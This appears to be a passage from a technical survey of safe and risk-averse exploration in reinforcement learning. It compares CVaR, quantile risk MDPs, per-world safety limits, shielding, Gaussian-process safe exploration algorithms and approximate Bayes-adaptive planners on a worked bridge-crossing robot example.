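Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to the total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. They contrast this with earlier methods that address only one source of risk, either guarding against unfavourable dynamics while averaging over chance outcomes, or guarding against unlucky outcomes when the dynamics are known. Their example is an automated taxi that sets out without knowing the day's traffic. It can learn which roads are busy, but it will still meet red lights and pedestrians at random, and the worst journeys combine heavy traffic with many red lights.

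CVaR is provably equal to the agent's expected return in a game where an imaginary adversary changes the probabilities to make that return as low as possible. The adversary can make bad worlds more likely under the prior and bad chance events more likely within each world. For any complete sequence of events in any world, the factors by which it multiplies the probabilities can have a product of at most 1/α. The adversary can use this allowance on the prior, on chance events, or on both.

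The original bridge is rotten with probability 20%. At α = 20%, the adversary can multiply a probability by five, which raises the probability of rot to 100%. The robot then plans as if the bridge were certainly rotten, so it runs no tests and refuses to cross. The same holds for every smaller α. At α = 50%, the adversary can only double a probability. Testing until one result leads by two then has a CVaR of about 2.4 points, which is better than refusing.

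The adversary's remaining budget, y, becomes part of the state, much like the admissible cost. It starts at α. When the adversary multiplies an outcome's probability by some factor and that outcome occurs, y is multiplied by the same factor. Once y reaches 1, the adversary can no longer change any probabilities, and the agent plans for the average return from then on.

Rigter and colleagues tested a tree-search algorithm for this game on two problems. In the first, an agent starts with 10 units of money and may bet six times without knowing its chance of winning. Under its prior, the chance of winning averages 91%. In the second, a car chooses among four types of road with unknown travel times. The table gives mean returns over 2,000 runs.

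| What the agent maximizes | Betting: worst 3% | Betting: worst 20% | Betting: all runs | Driving: worst 3% | Driving: worst 20% | Driving: all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.0 | 17.1 | 59.4 | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| CVaR at 20% | 0.0 | 20.1 | 46.8 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| CVaR at 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

In the driving problem, the most cautious agent gave up about 40% of its average return to make its worst journeys much better. In the betting game, it hardly bet, even though it estimated a 91% chance of winning each bet.

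The betting game also shows why the planner has to keep the belief. Another method maximized CVaR at 3% in the averaged model and still lost everything in the worst 3% of runs. In the averaged model, the chance of losing the first two bets is 1/11 × 1/11, or 0.8%. Under the belief, one loss is strong evidence of a bad game and raises the predicted chance of losing the next bet to 55%, so the chance of losing both is 5%.

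For each run, the experimenters drew the true environment from the agent's own prior, so the results do not show what happens when the prior is wrong. The algorithm also recomputes the belief at every point in its search, which rules out complicated priors, and the search grows exponentially with the number of steps.

CVaR covers both ignorance and chance but does not distinguish between them. A single robot crossing a bridge faces the same distribution of returns whether each bridge has an independent 1% chance of collapsing or there is a 1% chance that a shared design flaw will make every bridge collapse. The CVaR is therefore the same in both cases, even though the shared flaw could make a thousand robots fail together.

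### A quantile at each step

It is also possible to be cautious about ignorance alone. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, replace the average over θ in the Bellman equation with a quantile:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Q_α( Σₛ′ T_θ(s′|s, a) V(s′) ) ]

The sum inside the brackets averages over random outcomes in one possible world. Q_α then takes the α-quantile of that average across worlds, weighted by the current belief b. A low α makes the agent pessimistic about what it does not know, and an α above one half makes it optimistic. When the dynamics are known, random outcomes do not make the agent more cautious.

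The effect shrinks as data accumulate. For a fixed policy and a large number n of visits, the quantile shifts the estimated value of the next state by about z_α σ/√n. Here σ is the standard deviation of that value under the true dynamics, and z_α is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution, −1.28 for α = 10%. The size of the shift is about 0.13σ after 100 visits and 0.013σ after 10,000.

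Song and colleagues show that a low quantile can reveal a danger that an average hides. For example, suppose a safe action earns 0.5 points per step, which gives it a value of 5 with a discount factor of 0.9. A risky action leads permanently to 1 point per step in a good world, which has probability 80%, and to −1 per step in a bad world, which has probability 20%. The averaged model gives the risky action a value of 5.4, so an agent that uses this model chooses it and gets −9 if the bad world is the true one. An agent that uses the 20% quantile values the risky action at −9 and chooses the safe one.

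But the protection disappears abruptly. At a level of 21%, the quantile falls in the good world, and the agent values the risky action as if the bad world did not exist, even if that world loses a million points per step. CVaR changes gradually because it averages over all outcomes below the quantile.

An overall guarantee also requires a stricter confidence level at each step. Under their theorem, an agent with independent beliefs about each of 16 states needs a quantile level of about 0.7% per state, not 10%, to be 90% sure that a policy's performance from every state will be at least as good as calculated.

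### A cautious agent that never probes

The agent holds its belief fixed while it solves this equation and updates the belief only between rounds of planning. Song and colleagues construct an example in which this prevents the agent from ever learning something useful. The numbers below are one case that fits their conditions.

There are two possible worlds, a good one with probability 80% and a bad one with probability 20%. The discount factor is 0.9. At the start, the agent can take a safe action that earns 0.5 and leaves it where it is. It can instead probe, which earns nothing but takes it to one of two rooms. The room reveals which world the agent is in. From either room, the agent can keep earning 0.5 per step or open a door, which earns nothing at first. Behind the door, it earns 1 per step forever in the good world and nothing in the bad one.

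An agent that plans over its future beliefs would probe first. In the good world it would then open the door, for a total of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. In the bad world it would return to earning 0.5 per step, for a total of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The average is 7.38, compared with 5 for never probing.

The agent with a quantile level of 20% or less calculates differently:

1. In either room, it values the door by the bad world and gets 0, although by then it would know which world it was in.
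2. It therefore plans to take the safe action in both rooms, where its value would be 5.
3. Probing delays those rewards by one step and is worth only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the agent takes the safe action at the start.
4. The safe action has the same result in both worlds. The belief stays at 80% and 20%, and the next calculation gives the same answer.

The agent never probes. If it is in the good world, its policy is worth 3.1 points less than the best policy at every step, so its regret grows in proportion to time. Song and colleagues call this a "self-confirming trap", although nothing in the environment prevents the agent from leaving. The robot that never left the inner lane had the same problem.

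Some cautious agents would not probe even if they updated the belief during planning. An agent that maximizes the CVaR of its total return at a level of 20% considers only the bad world, where probing lowers its return from 5 to 4.5, so it would also stay where it is. But probing can lose at most half a point here. A separate limit on catastrophic costs would allow it, and an agent that maximized its average return under that limit would probe. This is a reason to apply caution to the catastrophe rather than to the whole return.

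### Becoming less cautious with time

Song and colleagues solve the problem by raising the quantile as the agent learns. They divide its experience into stretches of random length, with a chance of 1 − γ after every step that a new stretch begins. At the start of stretch k, the agent updates its belief and sets a separate level for every state and action:

α_k(s, a) = max{ 1 − δ r_k(s, a) ln(2k)/√k, α_min }

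Here r_k(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, divided by the average count over all states and actions. Untried actions count as tried once. The constant δ controls how cautious the agent is early on, and α_min is the lowest level allowed. The table uses δ = 1 and α_min = 0.2.

| Stretch | Level for an action tried an average number of times | Level for an action tried a tenth as often |
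|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The agent is pessimistic about most actions at first but soon becomes optimistic about those it has neglected, so it eventually tries the probe. At the platform, the same rule would eventually draw the robot towards the edge lane because the robot had avoided that lane.

They prove that the agent's regret, averaged over the prior, grows no faster than √T over T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average regret per step approaches zero. But they measure regret from the state the agent has reached, so a robot that has fallen off the platform incurs no further regret, and the bound does not show that the agent avoids such falls.

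The simulations do not test this either. In RiverSwim, a chain of states with a small reward at one end and a larger one at the other, an agent with a fixed level of 0.1 stayed near the small reward, while the agent with the rising level reached the larger reward. In a grid with icy squares and holes, a shortcut led into a hole with probability 70% or 90%. The agent with the rising level had less regret than one that planned with a model drawn at random from its belief. Falls in this grid are not permanent, because an agent in a hole gets out with probability 20% on each step, which takes five steps on average.

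Song and colleagues distinguish their problem from safe exploration, in which they say the risk belongs to the environment. The risk they consider comes from limited data and shrinks as data accumulate. The bridge example does not fit neatly into either category. The robot's risk comes entirely from not knowing whether the bridge is rotten, and a few tests can remove most of it. But if the robot gets its data by crossing, the risk shrinks only if the robot survives.

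## Safety limits that must hold in every plausible environment

A limit on the average over the belief gives the least protection in the worlds that the designer considers unlikely. The designer can instead require the limit to hold separately in every world that the agent has not ruled out. If Θ is the set of these worlds, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise Σ_θ b₀(θ) E_θ^π[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

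subject to E_θ^π[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ c for every θ in Θ

The prior still weights the rewards but no longer affects the safety limit. A policy that meets the limit in each world also meets it on average under any prior over Θ. For example, if an untested bridge has a 1% chance of being rotten, a 1% limit on the average risk allows the agent to cross it. A 1% limit in each world forbids this, because crossing would exceed the limit in any world where the bridge is rotten.

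### What the stricter limit costs at the bridge

In the original bridge example, a limit of 1% in each world forbids the best plan, which crosses at a lead of 2 and crashes with probability 1.22% if the bridge is rotten. The robot can meet the limit by waiting for a lead of 3 before it crosses, while still giving up at −2. On a rotten bridge, each test raises the lead by 1 with probability 0.1 and lowers it by 1 with probability 0.9. The standard formula for such a random walk gives the chance of reaching 3 before −2:

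(9² − 1)/(9⁵ − 1) = 80/59,048 = 0.14%

On a sound bridge the two probabilities change places, and the chance of crossing is (1 − 9⁻²)/(1 − 9⁻⁵), or 98.77%. The average number of tests is the average change in the lead divided by the average change per test, which is 0.8 in size. This gives 3.673 tests on a sound bridge and 2.492 on a rotten one, or 3.437 when weighted by the prior. The plan is therefore worth

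0.8 × 0.9877 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.00135 × 100 − 3.437 = 7.901 − 0.027 − 3.437 = 4.44

The stricter limit lowers the value from 5.22 to 4.44. Much of this loss arises because the lead must be a whole number, so the crash probability falls from just above the limit to far below it. A robot that makes at most two tests, and crosses only if both results are "sound", has a crash probability of exactly 1% on a rotten bridge and a value of 4.54. A robot that may choose at random can follow the original plan with a probability of just under 80% and otherwise wait for a lead of 3. Its crash probability on a rotten bridge is then 1%, and its value is 5.06.

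If the worst case applied to the robot's whole return and not only to the cost, the robot would run no tests and refuse to cross, as with CVaR.

The result also depends on which worlds the designer includes. Suppose Θ contains a third world, in which the bridge is rotten and the test is broken, so that every result is "sound". The robot can rule out this world only by seeing a "rotten" result. On a sound bridge, getting one takes ten tests on average, which uses up the whole reward for crossing. The robot's best policy is then to refuse at once in 99% of runs, even if the prior probability of the third world is one in a million. A world that unlikely would hardly affect a limit on the average.

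### One policy for many environments

The robot's problem is easy to solve by hand with two worlds, but *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) shows how hard it becomes with many. In a multi-environment MDP, the agent does not know which of a finite set of MDPs it is in. Such a model can describe an attacker guessing a fixed password, or a robot that does not know where an obstacle is.

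One such limit requires a single policy to reach a goal with probability 1 in every environment. This is strict, because any chance of entering a trap in any environment violates it. The exact prior does not matter as long as it gives every environment some weight, because a policy that succeeds with probability 1 on average must then succeed with probability 1 in each environment. The problem can therefore be written as a POMDP with the environment as the hidden part of the state, and the agent only needs to remember which environments are still possible.

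The list of plausible environments can only get shorter. If the agent observes a move that is impossible in some environment, it rules out that environment for good. In a general POMDP, the hidden state changes, so the set of possible states can grow again.

This makes the problem somewhat easier than its counterpart for POMDPs, but still hard. Deciding whether a suitable policy exists is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, but no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. For POMDPs the same question is EXPTIME-complete, so some cases provably need exponential time. Earlier work found a polynomial-time method for the case of exactly two environments.

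The hardness proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses. The agent sets some of the variables and chance sets the others, in a fixed order. Each clause has its own environment, in which the agent reaches the goal only if that clause is true. Because the agent does not know which environment it is in, it has to make every clause true, whatever values chance produces. Deciding whether this is possible is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

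Even when a safe policy exists, it may be too large to write down. Van der Vegt and colleagues construct a task with 2n environments, arranged in n pairs. In the first half, the agent rules out one environment in each pair. In the second half, it has n guesses at the true environment, just enough for the n that remain. An agent that forgets any of what it learned will fail in some environment, so a safe policy needs at least 2ⁿ memory states, which is more than a million for 40 environments.

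Planning can be as hard under uncertainty about observations as under uncertainty about dynamics. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) study the highest expected reward a policy can secure in its worst environment over a fixed number of steps. Earlier work had shown that this problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single POMDP. They find that it remains so even if all environments have the same dynamics and differ only in what the agent observes in each state. If all transitions and observations are deterministic, the problem is NP-complete. They also note that a set of environments without a prior is not a POMDP, because it has no distribution from which to draw the hidden environment.

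### Ruling out what is possible or what is plausible

An agent can be safe without knowing any probabilities by considering only what is possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a shield, a program that blocks every action after which the agent might no longer be able to avoid the forbidden states. To compute the shield, the designer needs a list of all possible transitions but not their probabilities, so the same shield works for every POMDP with that list. In the paper's experiments, an agent without a shield still made unsafe choices while learning, even though it received the set of possible states as an extra input.

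A shield would never allow the agent to cross the bridge, because no evidence can completely rule out rot. Even a rotten bridge can produce any number of "sound" results.

The policy that crosses at a lead of 3 avoids this problem because its 1% limit applies to the whole run, judged from the start. The robot would still be certain to crash if it crossed a rotten bridge, so the limit holds only because a rotten bridge seldom produces a lead of 3. An agent that rechecks the limit before every action cannot cross until it removes the rotten world from Θ, so it must discard worlds that are possible but no longer plausible.

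For example, the robot could discard the rotten world once its results are at least 100 times as likely on a sound bridge as on a rotten one. A lead of 2 makes them 81 times as likely, and a lead of 3 makes them 729 times as likely, so the robot crosses at 3. If the bridge is rotten, the probability that the lead ever reaches 3 is 1/729, or 0.14%, however many tests the robot runs. In general, a robot that chooses between two worlds with a threshold of 1/δ discards the true one with probability at most δ, whatever the prior.

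The worlds that the agent has not ruled out form a confidence set. In most work on safe exploration with such sets, the agent is pessimistic about safety, taking an action only if it is safe in every world in the set, but optimistic about reward or information, aiming for places that would be valuable in at least one of those worlds.

### Expanding a safe region step by step

A robot that moves through a continuous space faces infinitely many possible environments, so it cannot list them. It has to assume that a measurement in one place gives information about nearby places. Researchers usually express this assumption with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. At each point, the Gaussian process gives an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. A function called the kernel sets how quickly the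 similarity between the values at two points decreases with distance.

The SafeMDP algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues brought this approach to MDPs, building on earlier work on safe optimization. The agent knows where each action leads, and all transitions are deterministic. It does not know the safety value r(s), which must stay above a threshold h in every state it visits. For a Mars rover, for instance, this value depends on the steepness of the ground. The algorithm also assumes that r changes by at most L per unit of distance.

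1. The agent starts in a set of states that the designer knows to be safe. It must be able to travel between any two of them without leaving the set.
2. It computes an interval μ ± √β σ for the safety value of each state. The factor β is large enough that the true values lie inside all the intervals, at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. It classifies a new state as safe if a known safe state at distance x has a lower bound of at least h + Lx.
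4. It removes any state that it cannot reach, or from which it could not return, through safe states alone.
5. Among the remaining states, it looks for those where a favourable measurement would allow it to classify more states as safe. It travels to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates its estimates.

For example, suppose a rover sinks if the ground's firmness falls below 2, and firmness changes by at most 0.5 per metre. If the rover's lower bound on the firmness at its current position is 4.8, the ground is safe for (4.8 − 2)/0.5 = 5.6 metres in every direction. The rover can drive 5 metres and measure again. If the lower bound there is 3, it can go another 2 metres, and if the bound is 2.2, it can go only 40 centimetres.

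Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, finds all the states it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. This guarantee covers the entire run, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's applies to each planning step.

Their Mars simulation did not use the full guarantee. The β in the proof would have made the rover very cautious, so they fixed it at 2, which gives an interval of about 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. They write that this choice aims for safety at each step rather than over all steps together. They also had to tune the kernel so that the rover stayed safe but still explored. To partly offset the weaker guarantee, they set the slope limit at 25 degrees, although the rover could climb 30. The rover attempted no unsafe move in 525 rounds. A version that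 skipped step 5 and measured wherever uncertainty was highest was also safe but covered only a small part of the area.

If a strip of soft ground separates two firm areas, the method will never let the rover reach the far one, even if a route outside its map leads around the strip. The smoothness assumption also has to be true. A crack between two measurements would break the bound of 0.5 per metre, and the calculation would classify the crack as safe.

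### When the dynamics are unknown

SafeMDP leaves out the central difficulty of the exploration POMDP, because its agent knows where its actions lead. Three more recent algorithms apply the same approach to unknown dynamics: ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024, *ACTSAFE*), SageDynX (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025, *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*) and SOOPER (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*). All three assume that the next state is a smooth function of the current state and action, plus random noise, and that the designer knows a bound on how complicated this function is.

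| Algorithm | What the agent needs at the start | Safety guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Safe states, and the dynamics | It never visits an unsafe state | No |
| ActSafe | At least one safe policy | Expected cost stays within the budget in every episode | After each episode |
| SageDynX | A safe region, and a controller that keeps the agent inside it | It never leaves the permitted states | No |
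| SOOPER | A fallback policy that is safe under all plausible dynamics | Expected cost stays within the budget in every episode | After each episode |

In the table, 1 − δ is the probability that the true dynamics stay inside the confidence set if the smoothness assumptions hold. ActSafe and SOOPER apply their budget only to expected cost, so even a high 1 − δ gives little assurance that a single run will stay within it.

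**ActSafe** works with a set of policies where SafeMDP works with a set of states. A policy is safe if its expected cost is within the budget d under the worst dynamics f in the confidence set F:

max over f in F of J_c(π, f) ≤ d

In the first phase the agent ignores the task and follows whichever safe policy leads through the states and actions it is most uncertain about. As the confidence set shrinks, the worst case becomes less bad, so more policies qualify as safe. In the second phase the agent maximises reward within the enlarged set of safe policies. As and colleagues prove that the agent gets close to the best policy it could have reached by expanding the set in this way.

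In tests with Gaussian processes on two standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety cost over ten episodes of learning. A version that planned with the average model did incur safety costs, as did an exploration method without safety limits, but both reached a higher reward than ActSafe.

Gaussian processes become impractical when the agent receives only camera images, so for those tasks ActSafe replaced the confidence set with a small group of neural networks. Untrained networks cannot predict which actions are unsafe, so each agent had a warm-up period of 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total data, in which unsafe behaviour carried no penalty. After that, ActSafe broke its limits much less than the other algorithms, although one of them earned slightly more reward. In three harder navigation tasks, where the agent received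 a reward only at the goal, ActSafe broke the limit once. These results support the method, but the warm-up would be unacceptable on a real machine unless people supervised it or a simulator replaced it.

**SageDynX** learns in one continuous run. Prajapat and colleagues require each plan to keep the agent within its limits and return it to the safe region under all dynamics in the confidence set. The plan must also take the agent to a poorly understood state under at least one of those dynamics. The agent may not get there if the true dynamics differ from the ones the plan assumed, but a large enough deviation is itself informative, so Prajapat and colleagues write that "no optimistic plan is bad". The agent can also replan along the way. It always keeps a safe route back but does not need to take it.

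The algorithm stops exploring once the reward it can safely secure is close to the highest reward any plausible dynamics would allow. In simulation, a drone had to follow a heart-shaped path despite unknown aerodynamic effects, and a car had to race on a track. In both tasks, the algorithm's regret was about a tenth that of the alternatives, one of which explored before starting the task. Computing a plan for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time control. Prajapat and colleagues write that learning did not compromise safety, but their main comparison measures regret.

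**SOOPER** gives the agent a cautious fallback policy, which may come from a simulator or from old data. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback policy for the rest of the episode. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over. For example, if the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4, it can take an action with a pessimistic future cost of 5 but not one with a cost of 7. Finding the worst dynamics exactly would be intractable, so SOOPER's estimate adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost at each step, much as Moldovan and Abbeel did for the chance of return.

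Wendl and colleagues criticise ActSafe's first phase because the agent can perform arbitrarily badly while it explores. Their algorithm, SOOPER, optimises for reward and information together from the start. They prove that its total regret, measured against the best safe policy of an agent that knows the dynamics, grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout learning on all five simulated tasks, where the fallback policy was trained on altered dynamics and the agent then learned on the true ones. It was also tested on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. In five repetitions, the measured cost stayed within the limit, and the final policy earned about twice the reward of the fallback policy.

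For the proof to hold, that policy's expected future cost from every state must be no higher than that of the best safe policy. This is a demanding condition, because a policy that is safe along its usual route may not meet it in states it has never visited, and a learning agent will take it to those states.

### Comparison with planning over beliefs

At the bridge, a Bayes-optimal robot requires more evidence before crossing when a crash would lose more points. It crosses at a lead of 1 if a crash loses 10 points, and at a lead of 3 if a crash loses 1,000. A robot that uses a confidence set with δ = 1% waits for a lead of 3 in both cases, unless the designer chooses a different δ. This limit does not depend on the prior, but the designer has to decide how much safety is worth, because the model does not include that value.

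Confidence sets also do not measure the value of information. ActSafe's first phase sends the agent wherever its model is most uncertain, even if nothing it could learn there would change how it performs the task. SageDynX and SOOPER direct exploration towards the task, but they still reward uncertainty itself. In an exploration POMDP, the value of a measurement would depend on how it might improve later decisions. Calculating this is far from tractable with unknown functions in a continuous space, whereas SageDynX can replan many times a second.

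The two approaches differ most when evidence is not available. Suppose the robot cannot test the bridge, which has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being rotten. Crossing is worth 9.99 points on average, so a Bayes-optimal robot crosses. A robot that must be safe in every plausible world refuses, because it has seen nothing that rules out the world where the bridge is rotten.

It can refuse only because staying on the near side is safe in both worlds. Every method in this section relies on a safe option like this, which may be a region, a policy or a default action. Suppose instead that the robot is already sliding towards a ledge and has time to press one of two buttons. In one world only the left button stops it, and in the other only the right. Whatever the robot does, its probabilities of falling in the two worlds add up to at least 100%, so no policy can meet a limit of 1% in each. If the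 robot believes with 90% probability that the left button works, planning over beliefs still has it press left.

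## Approximate solutions and the caution they lose

Planning over beliefs solved the bridge example in a few lines because only five leads mattered. Most problems have too many beliefs to solve this way, and several common approximations save computation by leaving out the value of gathering information. At the bridge, the robot was safe only because its plan accounted for that value and it ran tests.

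### Why exact planning is out of reach

Suppose an agent has two actions, each with two possible outcomes, and earns at most 1 point per step with a discount factor of 0.9. Rewards after step 66 are worth less than 0.01 in total, so the agent can ignore them. But 66 steps can produce 4⁶⁶ different histories, or about 5 × 10³⁹. Counting how often each action led to each outcome reduces this number because counts ignore the order of events. If the environment has a single state, there are only 52,394 ways to divide 66 steps among four counts. With ten states there are 40 counts and up to 10²⁹ combinations, although the agent cannot reach all of them.

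No algorithm is likely to solve every case quickly. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that an algorithm can solve an ordinary MDP in polynomial time, but that the partially observed version over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. The infinite-horizon problem is undecidable even with discounting, which means that no algorithm can always determine whether some policy's expected total reward exceeds a given threshold. Discounting still allows an approximate answer, as the 66-step cut-off shows, so the practical obstacle is computing time.

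These results concern POMDPs in general, and an exploration POMDP is a special case in which the hidden θ never changes. The problem is still hard under this restriction, because the PSPACE-completeness proof by van der Vegt and colleagues for multi-environment MDPs uses a hidden environment that stays the same throughout.

According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to guarantee even a nearly optimal policy, meaning one within a constant factor or a constant amount of the best one. This is a worst-case result, and an approximation may still work well on a particular problem, so a designer has to find out how each approximation behaves on the problem at hand.

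### Shortcuts at the bridge

The table shows what happens when a robot uses each of five shortcuts on the original bridge, which is rotten with probability 20%.

| Method | What the robot assumes while planning | What it does | Average value | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planning | Each result will change its belief | Tests until one result leads by two | 5.22 | 0.24% |
| Optimism | The bridge is sound | Crosses at once | −12 | 20% |
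| Thompson sampling, redrawn each step | The bridge is in the condition it has just drawn | Waits until it draws a sound bridge, then crosses | −12 | 20% |
| Frozen belief | Its belief will never change | Refuses for ever | 0 | 0% |
| QMDP | The next step will reveal everything | Waits for ever | 0 | 0% |
| Two-move lookahead | It can run at most one more test before deciding | Tests until "sound" leads by two or "rotten" by one | 4.99 | 0.22% |

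**Optimism** means planning for the best world the agent considers plausible. The algorithms in the previous section were optimistic about reward or information but pessimistic about safety. Without that pessimism, the robot crosses at once. A related method, BOSS (Best of Sampled Set), draws several worlds from the belief and combines them optimistically. The bridge is sound in at least one of them with probability 96% for two draws and 99.97% for five. Drawing more samples therefore makes the robot more likely to cross immediately, even though more samples normally improve an estimate. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* reports a similar effect in its experiments, where a variant called SBOSS explored too much and scored worse as the number of samples grew.

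**Thompson sampling** draws one world from the belief and takes the best action for that world. A robot that knew the bridge's condition would have no reason to test it, so Thompson sampling never runs a test. The robot crosses when it draws a sound bridge and waits when it draws a rotten one. If it draws again at every step, it crosses after 1.25 draws on average and has a 20% chance of crashing, the same as if it had crossed at once. If it draws once and keeps to the result, it crosses in 80% of runs, whatever the bridge's true condition. Its crash probability is then 16% and its average value is −9.6.

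Both methods take little computation because the agent only has to solve an ordinary MDP, and they can work well when mistakes are mild. If a crash lost only 5 points, crossing at once would also be the Bayes-optimal plan. But at the original stakes, the best first action is a test, and neither method selects it because it is not the best action in either world.

A planner with a **frozen belief** works in the averaged model, or mean MDP. It values crossing at −12 and testing at −1, because it plans as if the test result won't change its belief and it will still refuse to cross. It appears cautious here only because the prior makes crossing unattractive. With a 5% chance of rot, the same planner values crossing at 4.5 points and crosses without testing, although testing once and then deciding would be worth about 7.

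**QMDP** makes the opposite assumption. It values each action as if the agent will know the full state from the next step onwards. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, since the robot expects to find out whether the bridge is sound without testing it. Testing is worth only 7, so the robot waits, learns nothing, and makes the same calculation again. It would not cross even after a hundred "sound" results, because waiting would still have a slightly higher estimated value.

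A small change to the example shows that QMDP's behaviour has little to do with the value of testing. Suppose waiting loses 2 points. QMDP then rates testing above waiting and happens to follow the exact plan, stopping at a lead of 2 in either direction. But if the tests are also right only half the time, QMDP keeps testing forever, losing a point each time, because it assumes that even a useless test will reveal everything.

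**Two-move lookahead** plans over only two moves but updates the belief correctly between them. The robot compares deciding now with running one test and then deciding, and repeats the comparison after every result. This method scores 0.23 points lower than exact planning and crashes slightly less often. Its only mistake is to give up after a single net "rotten" result, because two moves are too few to include the benefit of two further tests.

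Planning with a short horizon fails when evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose each test is right only 60% of the time but subtracts only 0.1 points. The robot then needs three more "sound" results than "rotten" ones before crossing has a positive value, so a planner that looks two moves ahead refuses to cross and never tests. Testing until "sound" leads by eight or "rotten" leads by six would be worth about 3.3 points. A planner has to look at least four moves ahead to see any benefit from the first test.

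### Adding a bonus for information

A frozen belief leaves out the value of information, so many methods restore part of that value with a bonus. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that a bonus based on information gain, the expected fall in the entropy of the belief, approaches zero as the agent becomes certain of the dynamics. A bonus for prediction errors need not approach zero. At the bridge, a test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time however much the robot knows, so the robot could keep earning a bonus for surprising results.

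Information gain avoids that problem but does not account for danger. At the start, one test provides 0.36 bits of information about the bridge, while crossing provides 0.72 bits because it reveals the bridge's condition completely. Suppose the robot considers only its next action and adds a fixed number of points per bit to the expected reward. Below about 2.8 points per bit, it refuses to cross and runs no tests. Between 2.8 and 30, it begins with a test. Above 30, it crosses at once to learn the bridge's condition.

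Even a bonus that makes the robot start with a test can make it stop testing at the wrong point. With a bonus of 5 points per bit, the robot crosses at a lead of 1 and gives up at −2. That plan has an average value of 4.33, not counting the bonus, and its crash probability of 2.2% is nine times that of the exact plan. The designer could find a better bonus by trial and error, but doing so on a real bridge would cause crashes.

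EUBRL, the algorithm by Ma and Lee from December 2025, plans with a frozen belief and changes how the bonus enters the reward:

r̃(s, a) = (1 − P_U) r_b(s, a) + P_U E_b(s, a), where P_U = E_b(s, a)/E_max

Here r_b is the expected reward under the current belief, E_b measures the agent's uncertainty about the action, and E_max is the largest value E_b can take. EUBRL partly replaces the expected reward with uncertainty, instead of adding an ordinary bonus to it, because early estimates of reward are unreliable.

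For example, suppose E_max is 10, a familiar action earns 5 points, and an unfamiliar one has an expected reward of 1. When the agent's uncertainty about the unfamiliar action is at its maximum, it values that action at 10 points and prefers it. Once the uncertainty has fallen by half, the action is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 points, and the agent returns to the familiar one. At maximum uncertainty the expected reward has no effect, so the agent ignores low estimates that should have served as warnings as well as unreliable high ones. A robot that had never fallen from the platform could also assign a high reward to the ground below, unless its prior made it confident about what happens there.

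Ma and Lee prove strong results about how quickly the agent learns. For rewards between 0 and 1, a broad class of priors, and S states, A actions and T steps, its regret grows at a rate of about

√(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5

for large T, ignoring constants and logarithms. This nearly matches the best rate that any algorithm can achieve. But like Song and colleagues, they measure regret from the state the agent has reached, so the bound does not show that the agent avoids falls.

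They also limit the number of steps on which the agent's policy is worse than the best one by more than ε. This limit is on the order of SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) + S²A/(ε(1 − γ)²). With ten states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 1, each term is 20,000 before constants and logarithms. The limit is useful for comparing learning algorithms, but it cannot protect a robot that one bad step would destroy.

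### Searching a tree of possible futures

Instead of fixing the belief and adding a bonus, an agent can approximate the full Bellman equation by simulation. BAMCP (Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning), the algorithm introduced in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, builds a tree of possible futures from the agent's current position and history. It repeats four steps until its planning time runs out:

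1. It draws one possible environment θ from the current belief.
2. It simulates a sequence of actions in that environment. At each point already in the tree, it chooses the action with the highest Q + c√(ln N/Nₐ), where Q is the action's average return so far, N is the number of visits to that point, and Nₐ is the number of times it has tried the action there.
3. When it reaches a new point, it adds that point to the tree and completes the simulation with a simple default policy.
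4. It updates the average return of every action that it took in the tree.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average return, observes the real outcome, updates its belief and starts a new search.

Like Thompson sampling, BAMCP draws one world at a time, but it does not choose the best action for that world. At each point in its search tree, it averages returns from many worlds, so its choices depend only on the simulated history. The tree can therefore represent a plan that begins with a test.

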